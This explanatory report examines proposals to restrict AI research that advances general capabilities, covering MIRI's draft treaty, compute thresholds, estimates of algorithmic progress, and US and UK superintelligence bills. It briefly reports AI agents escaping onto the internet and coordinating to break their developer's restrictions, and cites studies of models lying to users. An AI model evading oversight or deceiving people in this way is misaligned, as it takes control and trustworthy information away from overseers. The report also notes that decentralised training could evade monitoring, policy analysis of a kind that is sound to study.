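# Restricting AI research that advances general capabilities: how a controlled list could be defined, updated and enforced

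## What a restricted-research list is and who has proposed one

A restricted-research list is an official list of artificial intelligence (AI) topics that researchers may study only under monitoring or not at all. The idea comes from proposals to halt or slow the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Much of the content of those proposals concerns who may hold large numbers of AI chips and how much computation may go into building a new system, while the list covers research into better methods and better chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest version so far, as part of a model treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

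### Chips, data and algorithms

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, names computing power, data and algorithms as the main drivers of AI progress. A training run combines all three. A modern AI model is a neural network, which is essentially a very large formula with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a typical run, the model predicts, for example, the next word of a text. Software then measures the error and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced it. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model predicts well and has also gained abilities that nobody programmed into it. Developers call the first long run on general data pre-training. Later runs, called post-training, turn the model into a product such as an assistant that follows instructions.

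"Algorithms" here means the methods for laying out the neural network, adjusting its parameters, dividing the work among thousands of chips, and choosing and cleaning the data.

Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, such as multiplications. Each operation is one FLOP. Chips differ in how many operations they perform per second, so the MIRI draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip that performs about 990 trillion operations per second at the usual precision. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in about two years.

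Algorithmic progress lowers the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues think it has cut the requirement by a factor of about three each year. If they are right, a fixed cap on FLOP allows more capable models every year.

### The two aims of a list

One aim of a restricted-research list is to stop advances in general capabilities, meaning abilities that carry over to many kinds of task. The list would include a much more efficient way to train general-purpose models, for example, but normally not a program that reads medical scans. The MIRI draft explicitly permits such application-specific work.

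The other aim is to protect the monitoring. Research on decentralised training, in which a developer trains one model on chips in several places joined by ordinary network links, might not make any model smarter. But inspectors look for big concentrations of chips, and if decentralised training worked well at large scale, a developer could spread a training run over a hundred small sites, making it much harder to detect.

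The draft divides listed research into two classes. Controlled research may go ahead if the government concerned monitors it and opens it to international review. Nobody may do, fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist banned research. The draft uses "restricted research" for both classes, whereas Scher later uses it for the banned class alone. The wider sense suits a list better because a list has to cover both. Scher gives the example of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to stop research on more capable frontier models but could go on serving the models they already had.

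The same draft includes a separate technique whitelist. Developers may use only the methods on this list in medium-sized training runs, so an unfamiliar algorithm in the training code would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

### Limits and institutions in the MIRI draft

Around the research list stands a set of numerical limits on training and hardware.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
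|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, monitoring, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, whitelisted methods only |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibition |
| Chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Declaration to the international authority and a place in a monitored facility |

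These are low limits by current standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use computation as a proxy. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system either, so they set the limits low to leave a margin, partly to absorb future algorithmic progress. They call the numbers their best guesses.

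The post-training limit exists because developers have already released many large models for anyone to download. A treaty could not realistically stop people from running those copies, but it could forbid large modifications, so the draft counts any further training of a model older than the agreement as post-training. The draft allows for exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

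Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of the draft, compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Few private individuals would own close to that many. A researcher who tested a new training method on a small model would also stay below every threshold in the table, and only the research list would cover that work.

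Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical staff's decisions. Those staff would form the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), led by a Director-General whom the council appoints. The CTB's Research Controls division would keep the list of restricted research, sort entries into controlled and banned, answer researchers' questions about where the boundaries are, and revise the list subject to the council's veto. Every member state would send a representative to that division. Other countries could join the agreement without gaining a seat on the council, although the council could expand.

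### From a book to a draft agreement

The proposal grew out of an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that if anyone builds ASI with anything like present techniques and understanding, humans will go extinct. They conclude that one careful country or company cannot protect itself by abstaining, because a system built elsewhere would be just as deadly. Restrictions on research were part of the plan early on. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025), a talk dated August of that year, included them alongside bans on large-scale training.

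The book's website carries an earlier version of the agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its drafters say they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law. The FLOP limits match those of the later draft, as does the cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which is twice the figure the book gives as clearly safe. The institutions are quite different. In the earlier version, an International Superintelligence Agency would have answered to a council of fifteen states, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and most decisions would have needed only a majority.

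By November 2025, the proposed council had shrunk to two members. Scher and colleagues justify the change by pointing to where power over AI lies, and add that an agreement is easier to modify when few parties have to consent. They also narrowed the agreement's article on research. The drawback of a two-member council is that every other country would accept limits on its scientists that the United States or China could block it from changing.

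Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a shorter version under the same title, without the treaty articles in the longer report, in the proceedings of a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI on 15 July 2026. MIRI's other paper that summer examined how one government could check that another is obeying the research restrictions, a problem the draft had only sketched. In it, Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, from whistleblower rewards to automated code review, but deliberately leaves open which research a government should prohibit, so the paper doesn't help with writing the list itself.

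MIRI's *Summary* describes a gradual path to the agreement, which MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all at once. The United States and China would begin with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. Negotiated limits on training and research would come only after that.

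### Supporters and opponents of a prohibition

Scher and colleagues want ASI prohibited mainly because they think developers are not on course to make it safe. Training shapes a model's behaviour but doesn't let engineers specify its goals, and a system much more capable than people could pursue goals incompatible with human survival. Whether or not they shared this reasoning, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, according to the conference version of Scher and colleagues' paper.

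Politicians who favour a ban give loss of control as their main reason. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar are sponsoring a bill in the US Congress. Their September 2026 press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites an incident in July in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind a British bill, argues in PoliticsHome that a superintelligent system would itself be a threat, as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else. Some people inside the companies agree. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff who thinks superintelligence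 could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

Opponents' main objection is that a ban would cover too much. Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the American bill would outlaw. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives this objection some support because its definition of superintelligence includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. A narrower definition might answer the objection.

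Governments have given a different reason, the cost to innovation. In a House of Lords exchange in February 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief (2026), a speaker for the then British government promised to legislate on AI where necessary but "without stifling innovation", and to keep the country competitive. The next government will not support Sobel's bill either, but Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it is exploring narrower measures against national security risks. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI in general.

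Scher and colleagues concede much of this. They expect that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, giving up the American lead, imposing costs on industry and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They write that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend it as the lesser danger.

Someone may want to outlaw superintelligence, or pause the largest training runs, without supporting a list that restricts university research. Of the two bills, the British one comes closer to such a list. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would let ministers name research objectives that nobody may pursue, beginning with the automation of AI research.

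### The position in December 2026

No country appears to have a restricted-research list of this kind in force. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear secrecy, export controls, secret patents and the genetic engineering guidelines of the 1970s as precedents, but no existing list of AI research. They also acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

In the United States, the Sanders and Casar bill would ban ASI and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, but Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In Britain, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The United States and China would have to lead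 any agreement, and the closest they have come to starting one is the bilateral dialogue and incident channel that Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026), which resembles the early steps on MIRI's path. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI" (November 2026).

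## Deciding whether research must be restricted as well as computing power

The main objection to capping the size of training runs without restricting research is that the cap limits capabilities less as methods improve. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time their proposed agreement took effect, models trained at its 10^24 FLOP limit would already be more capable, "potentially much more" so, than models trained with the same amount of computing power now.

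Peter Barnett of MIRI, who co-wrote the draft agreement, explains in *The Closing Window* (2026) how more efficient training weakens control. Inside monitored data centres, developers become able to train dangerous models without exceeding the cap, so regulators have to lower it. Outside them, clusters too small to monitor become big enough to train such models. Regulators could lower the cluster limit too, but not indefinitely. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to 0.16 to give the same protection, and inspectors would have to look for single graphics cards. Barnett thinks control through chips would probably become infeasible at about that point. Better chips and decentralised training would also weaken the cap.

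A cap on its own therefore buys time. How much time depends on how fast methods improve, which nobody has measured well.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually express progress as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches a fixed test score with 10^22 FLOP and the old method needed 10^23, the gain is a factor of 10.

The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of more computation from the effect of better methods. The computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, which most later authors round to 3. Growth in computation still improved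 performance more than better methods did over those years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which implies a similar pace of about 2.5-fold a year.

Some recent estimates are much higher. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) looked at models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several scores on an index of ten tests, Scher fitted a trend line to the models that had reached the score with less computation than any earlier model. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines. Scher's overall forecast was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

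Some individual models have achieved gains of this size. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on tests and took about a tenth of the computation to train. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, with Meta, which used 30.8 million hours on better chips to train a Llama 3.1 model that performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

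Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, revisits the question in Epoch AI's 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho now guesses 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Barnett's range of 3 to 60 times covers most of this literature but not the newest low figure, 1.57 times a year, from Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). Patel and Han ran experiments instead of comparing published models. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two, using at most 10^19 FLOP. Over the six years, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. The 1.57 figure compares the newest recipe and data together with the oldest pair.

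### Why the estimates differ

Some of the gap comes from what each estimate includes. Ho and colleagues covered pre-training only. Scher's figures also include gains from post-training, such as training a model to reason at length before it answers. A reasoning model needs less computation for training partly because it uses more each time it runs.

Scher's figures also include distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Scher distinguishes "catch-up", the rate at which developers reach a level of ability that already exists, from progress at the frontier, where there is no better model to copy. Both rates matter for a training cap, but at different times. Developers could use today's best models to reach similar abilities while staying under the cap, at something like the catch-up rate. No superintelligence exists to distil, so progress towards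 one would happen at the frontier rate, which is probably slower.

The data are also thin. Scher's lines fall at rates from about 2-fold to nearly 30,000-fold a year, and a single model can change a line's slope. The first point on one line is xAI's Grok 3. About a week after its release, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same band of scores with an estimated tenth or so of the computation. As Scher points out, methods did not improve tenfold in that week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, the result fell from about 60-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16. The older estimate assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. According to Epoch AI's review, the 95% interval around the original figure of 3 now runs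 from 1.5 to 64.

Even when estimates of algorithmic progress agree, the agreement may be a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates that cluster around a factor of 3 or 4 per year and argues that they describe different things, since two concern the cost of training a model and one concerns the cost of running it.

Scale is the most important complication. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gains of 2012 to 2023 to individual innovations. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000-fold improvement over that period. Gundlach and colleagues removed one innovation at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold improvement, and adding estimates from other papers still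 left the total below 100-fold.

They found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. The advantage of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, over the older LSTM design grew with the size of the run, from a factor of about 6 at 10^15 FLOP to 26 at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, it reached 352. A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of data added a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could explain. Much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions was therefore the growing benefit of a couple of inventions as training runs got larger. The extrapolation is long, though, since the largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP.

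Scale also makes the rate of efficiency growth depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger transformers, all with the same refinement, whose efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. Patel and Han give the small scale of their work as one reason their rate is so low.

### How long a cap would last

By early 2026 the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be trained within a 10^24 FLOP cap once methods are 100 times as efficient. If efficiency grows r-fold each year, a 100-fold gain takes log 100 / log r years. That is about 4.2 years at 3-fold annual growth, 2 years at 10-fold, 1.1 years at 60-fold, and about 10 years at Patel and Han's figure of 1.57-fold.

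The same calculation applies to the draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which is also 100 times smaller than its cap. An ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today could be achieved in an unreported run after the same number of years.

These figures are based on the assumption that progress is even across abilities, which it may not be. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score achievable with a given amount of pre-training. That score stayed largely stable from one generation to the next on four of six tests, but kept rising in mathematical reasoning. On this evidence, a cap could hold some abilities in place for years while others kept improving.

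*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the improvement in top models to computation, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, and only a modest part to better methods. This doesn't show that a cap on computing power would be enough, because the paper also finds that methods matter much more for small, efficient models, which a cap would leave legal.

### Whether a cap would slow research by itself

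Someone who accepts all this could still oppose a research list by arguing that research needs chips too, so a strict cap on computing power would limit experiments and slow progress in methods without any restriction on research itself. Gundlach and colleagues give this view its best support. If most gains come from running a few good methods at ever larger scale, then capping the scale would also prevent further gains of that kind. They write that limits on computing power "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress". Researchers restricted to small experiments would also have trouble telling good ideas from bad ones. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described how many innovations look good in small experiments and disappoint in large ones.

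Economists have tried to measure how much a chip shortage would slow research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) gathered data on staff, wages, chip prices and computation at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily extra researchers can make up for missing computation. A value above 1 means that researchers can largely replace chips, while 0 means that extra researchers are useless without extra chips.

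Their basic model gave 2.58. When they instead measured a company's computation by how many experiments close to frontier size it could run, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0, so the same data support opposite conclusions depending on this one assumption. The data are also weak. There are 27 observations, and research computation is set at one third of training computation for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI. Scher concedes that nobody has publicly established to what extent computation limits frontier research.

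The reply to the starvation argument rests on how much computation past innovations used. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) identified 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and worked out from the original papers how much computation each had used. A limit of 8 H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of about 10^21 FLOP, the total used to train GPT-2. The draft agreement's reporting limits are looser, at 16 H100-equivalents and 10^22 FLOP per run.

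The transformer gained more from scale than any other innovation on the list, but discovering it took little computing power. All the experiments in the original paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 at full speed could perform in half a day. The inventors used a single machine with eight older chips, and the transformer's advantage was already visible in tiny models. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although testing some of them required many chips at once.

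Barnett's count has gaps that mostly favour the view that a cap on computing power would itself slow research. It leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, and it covers neither post-training nor the unpublished methods of closed companies. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, the amount also grew about 2.5 times a year. If the trend holds, the median innovation of 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s, and the median will be around 10^24 FLOP if innovations that need almost no operations are excluded. A cap as low as the draft's might then severely constrain research. But the trend comes from years when leading laboratories had plenty of chips and little reason to economise. Barnett expects researchers under a cap to run smaller experiments, stop bad ones earlier and look for methods that suit small models.

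Another problem with the starvation argument is that a cap shrinks the experiments researchers need as well as those they can run. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, the relevant quantity is research computation divided by the size of a frontier training run. If the law limits frontier runs to 10^24 FLOP, a run of 10^22 FLOP is a test at one hundredth of full size, and 16 H100s at full speed could complete about fifty a year.

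A cap would therefore probably slow research without stopping it. Patel and Han held scale fixed and still saw gains of 1.57 times a year, which gives a rough idea of how much progress might continue under a cap. However, many of the methods they tested came from people with access to far more computation. If that rate of gain applied at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredfold margin would last about a decade without any research list. Catch-up through distillation could be much quicker.

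In his 2026 paper, Barnett says that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That estimate is at the pessimistic end. At a rate of 60 times a year, a hundredfold margin between the cap and the level where danger begins would last 13 months, and a tenfold margin would last under seven. A low cap may be enough for a halt of a year or so. It would be enough for the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind only if even the lowest estimates of the rate proved too high.

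### How far research would have to fall

How much restricting research would help depends on how progress responds to research effort. The table below gives illustrative figures, not forecasts, for the years until methods become 100 times as efficient, both at today's rate of progress and with research effort at 10% of today's level. In one case, the logarithmic rate of progress is proportional to effort. In the other, it is proportional to the square root of effort, because researchers often duplicate each other's work, so losing some of them slows progress less than their numbers suggest.

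| Rate of progress today | Years at today's rate | Years at 10% of effort, proportional | Years at 10% of effort, square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times a year | 10 | 102 | 32 |
| 3 times a year | 4.2 | 42 | 13 |
| 10 times a year | 2.0 | 20 | 6.3 |
| 60 times a year | 1.1 | 11 | 3.6 |

The bottom right-hand figure should worry supporters of a list. If efficiency grows 60-fold a year and progress scales with the square root of research effort, removing nine tenths of all research still leaves efficiency growing about 3.6-fold a year, faster than the historical rate Ho and colleagues measured.

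The table may understate the delay, because today's rates come from a workforce that keeps growing. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that staff numbers at leading laboratories grow about 2.3 times a year. Tadepalli also estimates that each doubling of all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, although this estimate is very uncertain and mainly concerns the cost of running models, not training them. While the workforce grows at that pace, total research doubles about every ten months. If the workforce stopped growing, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. At a tenth of today's effort, and ignoring duplicated work, the first doubling would take almost twelve years. AI systems that did the research themselves could cancel this slowdown, since a ban that deters people would not necessarily reduce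 the number of AI systems doing research.

Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative and dependent on how credible enforcement is. Experience in other sciences offers some check on the estimate, though no government has tried such a ban on AI research. If progress would otherwise be 60-fold a year and the square-root rule holds, a hundredfold margin lasts 3.6 years if 10% of the effort remains and 11 years if 1% does.

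## Wording the list

How much a list would reduce research effort depends on which projects its wording covers. A cap on training runs can be a number, because every run can be measured in FLOP. Research has no comparable unit, so a list has to describe the research it restricts. Drafters have tried four kinds of description: the outcome of the research, the researcher's purpose, named activities, and a set of approved techniques with everything else forbidden.

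A description can fail by missing dangerous work, by catching harmless work, or by leaving researchers unable to tell, before they start a project, whether the rule applies to them. The blogger tsvibt (2024) argues in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* that if the boundary were clear, people who want to do other kinds of AI research could safely work outside it and would have less reason to oppose the ban. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at human level across all cognitive tasks.)

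### Outcomes

The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, defines its target by what a finished system can do. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text unveiled on 23 September bans building or deploying a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It also bans any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, Cappelletti reports.

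The definition changed in under three weeks. The summary that Sanders and Casar issued when they announced the bill covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. In the later text, as Stan describes it, a system has to do better than people in most domains. This partly addresses the critics' objection that the ban would cover AI already in use, but a court would still have to decide how many domains there are and whether law, for example, is one domain or many.

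The bill also covers systems short of superintelligence. Its pause would apply to any system trained with 10^25 or more operations, and companies would need a charter to build one after the pause ended. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. The difference between a ban and a warning sign matters because Scher and colleagues cite several studies in which current models lied to their users, so a literal ban on systems that can deceive people would cover products in daily use. Casar, however, says the bill would not pause all AI.

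Very little of this applies to research. Someone who found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, and tested it on a small model, would not have built a superintelligence and would have stayed far below 10^25 FLOP.

The British bill also starts from an outcome, but avoids comparing machines with people. In ControlAI's published draft, an ASI system is one that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition excludes a harmless program that is superhuman at mathematics, but might include a specialised hacking tool that could disable police networks, even if the tool is not generally intelligent. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a proposed change to a cyber security bill, instead defines superintelligence as systems that can compromise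 national security on their own, escape human oversight and upend international stability.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 forum essay by a lawyer who has worked for technology companies, criticises definitions based on outcomes. If a law prohibits whatever causes human extinction, nobody can apply it before the harm happens, and nobody will be left to enforce it afterwards. Regulators of other risks act earlier. European data protection authorities can fine a company for poor security before anyone steals data, and American export law punishes unlicensed shipments of restricted software whatever the exporter intended.

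The American and British definitions avoid the literal version of this objection because they depend on what a system can do, so a court need not wait for a catastrophe. A weaker version still applies because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer might discover the offence only by testing the finished model. Researchers are in a worse position, because whether a paper on training methods leads to superintelligence depends on what other people do with it, perhaps years later.

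The lawyer would define precursors as precisely as nuclear agreements do. Those agreements use figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg over 300 km. As illustrations for AI, the lawyer suggests thresholds for a system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically.

In the comments, one reader pointed out that most proposed bans already rely on computing power, and the lawyer agreed that the original claim was too broad. Another reader compared the idea with the former American ban on assault weapons, which specified features precisely. The reader argued that many of those features concerned a rifle's appearance, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. Eight kilograms of plutonium is a useful threshold because a bomb needs a certain amount. Nobody has found a quantity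 that tracks the danger of a research project in the same way.

### Purposes

The main offence in ControlAI's draft depends on the researcher's state of mind. A person commits it by intentionally engaging in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" an ASI system, or by acting with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

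Intent is the easiest test for researchers to apply to themselves, since people generally know what they are trying to do. It would cover companies that openly aim at superintelligence, but a company could avoid it by rewriting its mission statement and running the same experiments. It would also miss people who make a general advance while pursuing something else, as the inventors of the transformer did while working mainly on machine translation.

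The draft deals with some of this by ruling out certain defences to a charge of intentional development: that the work was meant to be beneficial, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that it was a by-product of research for other purposes.

Recklessness covers people who did not intend to build ASI. The prosecution would have to show a substantial risk that the work could develop or facilitate ASI, and that the accused either failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. The law would presume a substantial risk if the work had resulted in, or had a material connection with, a material improvement in one of four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. An improvement is material if an expert in testing AI would consider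 it a meaningful increase.

This presumption could cover much general research. A better training method tends to improve a model's hacking along with its other abilities, and the researcher might learn of the improvement only after someone else had used the method in a large model. The draft offers a defence, but the accused must prove that they did not intend to take part in anything that "would or might" contribute to an offence, had no reasonable way of knowing that they were doing so, and took every reasonable step to avoid it.

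Ministers would reduce the uncertainty by prescribing precautions, such as filtering training data and not rewarding dangerous skills during training. Ignoring these precautions would normally be enough to establish recklessness. Following them would help the accused but not guarantee an acquittal, because the court must also consider whether the risk was foreseeable and whether there were warnings.

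*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* proposes strict liability, under which the offender's intent and knowledge are irrelevant. Strict liability is reasonable when the forbidden act is as definite as shipping listed software without a licence, but combined with a vague definition and a life sentence, it would punish people for bad luck.

Tsvibt asked whether vagueness was really a problem, since ordinary law often relies on fuzzy definitions. The lawyer replied that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but may not survive a mistake about AGI. The lawyer also expected a ban to be written as product safety law, with fines that companies could treat as a business cost. Both 2026 bills include prison terms, which makes that less of a worry.

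If penalties are heavy, vague wording could deter research that the list doesn't ban. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to want to stay within the law, and someone facing a possible life sentence would probably avoid any work that might be illegal. Supporters of a halt might welcome this, since delaying AI progress by many years would require cutting research effort by at least 90%. But it would also burden some people doing lawful work on applications.

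### Named activities in the two MIRI drafts

Both MIRI drafts put their list in Article VIII. The earlier one, on the If Anyone Builds It website, names activities quite directly. The November 2025 draft keeps most of the headings but adds conditions about the activities' effects.

| Subject | Draft on the book's website | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| General test | Research that meets any of five conditions | Only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification |
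| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that raises capabilities or makes development, deployment or use more efficient | Improvements for general-purpose systems that would "significantly" raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed |
| AI other than machine learning | All research | Research that meets the general test |
| Decentralised training | All such methods, and methods optimised for consumer hardware | Methods that would enable ASI outside monitored facilities or evade the training thresholds |
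| Chips | Better fabrication; faster or more efficient designs | Essentially the same |
| Specific applications | No exemption | Permitted and encouraged if they do not advance general cognitive capabilities |

The earlier wording on training methods is very broad. An engineer who found a way to run a chatbot on 5% less electricity would have been doing restricted research, because the wording covers improvements to the efficiency of "use". The November wording allows most such work, which seems right if the aim is to stop progress toward ASI while keeping existing services.

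The drawback of the change is that small advances add up. At the historical rate, methods become about three times as efficient each year, which takes only 23 successive improvements of 5%, none of which anyone would call dramatic. Yet Scher and colleagues give "the fast grind of algorithmic progress" as their first reason for restricting research. In their notes on Article VIII, they call for a ban on all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, which is much closer to the old wording than to the new.

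How much this matters depends on where progress comes from. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that two innovations account for most of the explained gains since 2012, a rule against dramatic advances would have covered both. If progress comes mainly from many small refinements, the November list would leave most of it unrestricted.

The qualifiers also make it harder to know in advance whether the rule applies. Under the earlier wording, anybody trying to improve frontier training methods could assume that the project was restricted. Under the November wording, the answer depends on the size of the gain, which the experiment is usually meant to measure. The transformer's advantage, for example, became enormous only with scale. Read literally, the rule may apply only to successful research, because a failed attempt does not reduce the computation needed. The draft provides for researchers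 to report inadvertent discoveries through a secure channel, but this does not prevent the discoveries.

The drafts also differ on methods that make a finished model more capable without retraining it, for instance by having it reason for longer. Scher and colleagues want the ban to cover these methods. The earlier list would include them as improvements in deployment or use. The November entry mentions only methods "for training", so a regulator would have to rely on the general test to cover them.

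The earlier draft covers every alternative to machine learning, including the rule-based programs that researchers have written since the 1950s. This is clear, but it means that a hospital group working on a logic-based diagnosis program would be doing restricted research, while a group training a neural network for the same purpose might not be. The November draft avoids this by restricting other paradigms only where they would advance toward ASI. It mentions brain-inspired AI and fast genetic algorithms, which improve programs by repeated variation and selection, as possible later additions. The risk of this narrower rule is that a new paradigm might give little warning. Scher and colleagues think alternatives would probably need far less computing power than present methods, in which case the limits on chips would not stop them either.

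The exemption for applications is the most valuable addition for ordinary scientists, but it gives them less certainty than it appears to. One paragraph exempts application research that doesn't advance general capabilities "toward ASI levels". The next permits it only if it doesn't advance general capabilities at all. A project that slightly improved models' general reasoning would meet the first condition but fail the second. The examples include "scientific discovery", which is broad enough to cover a system that forms hypotheses, writes code and runs experiments in any field.

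### A proposed test for general research

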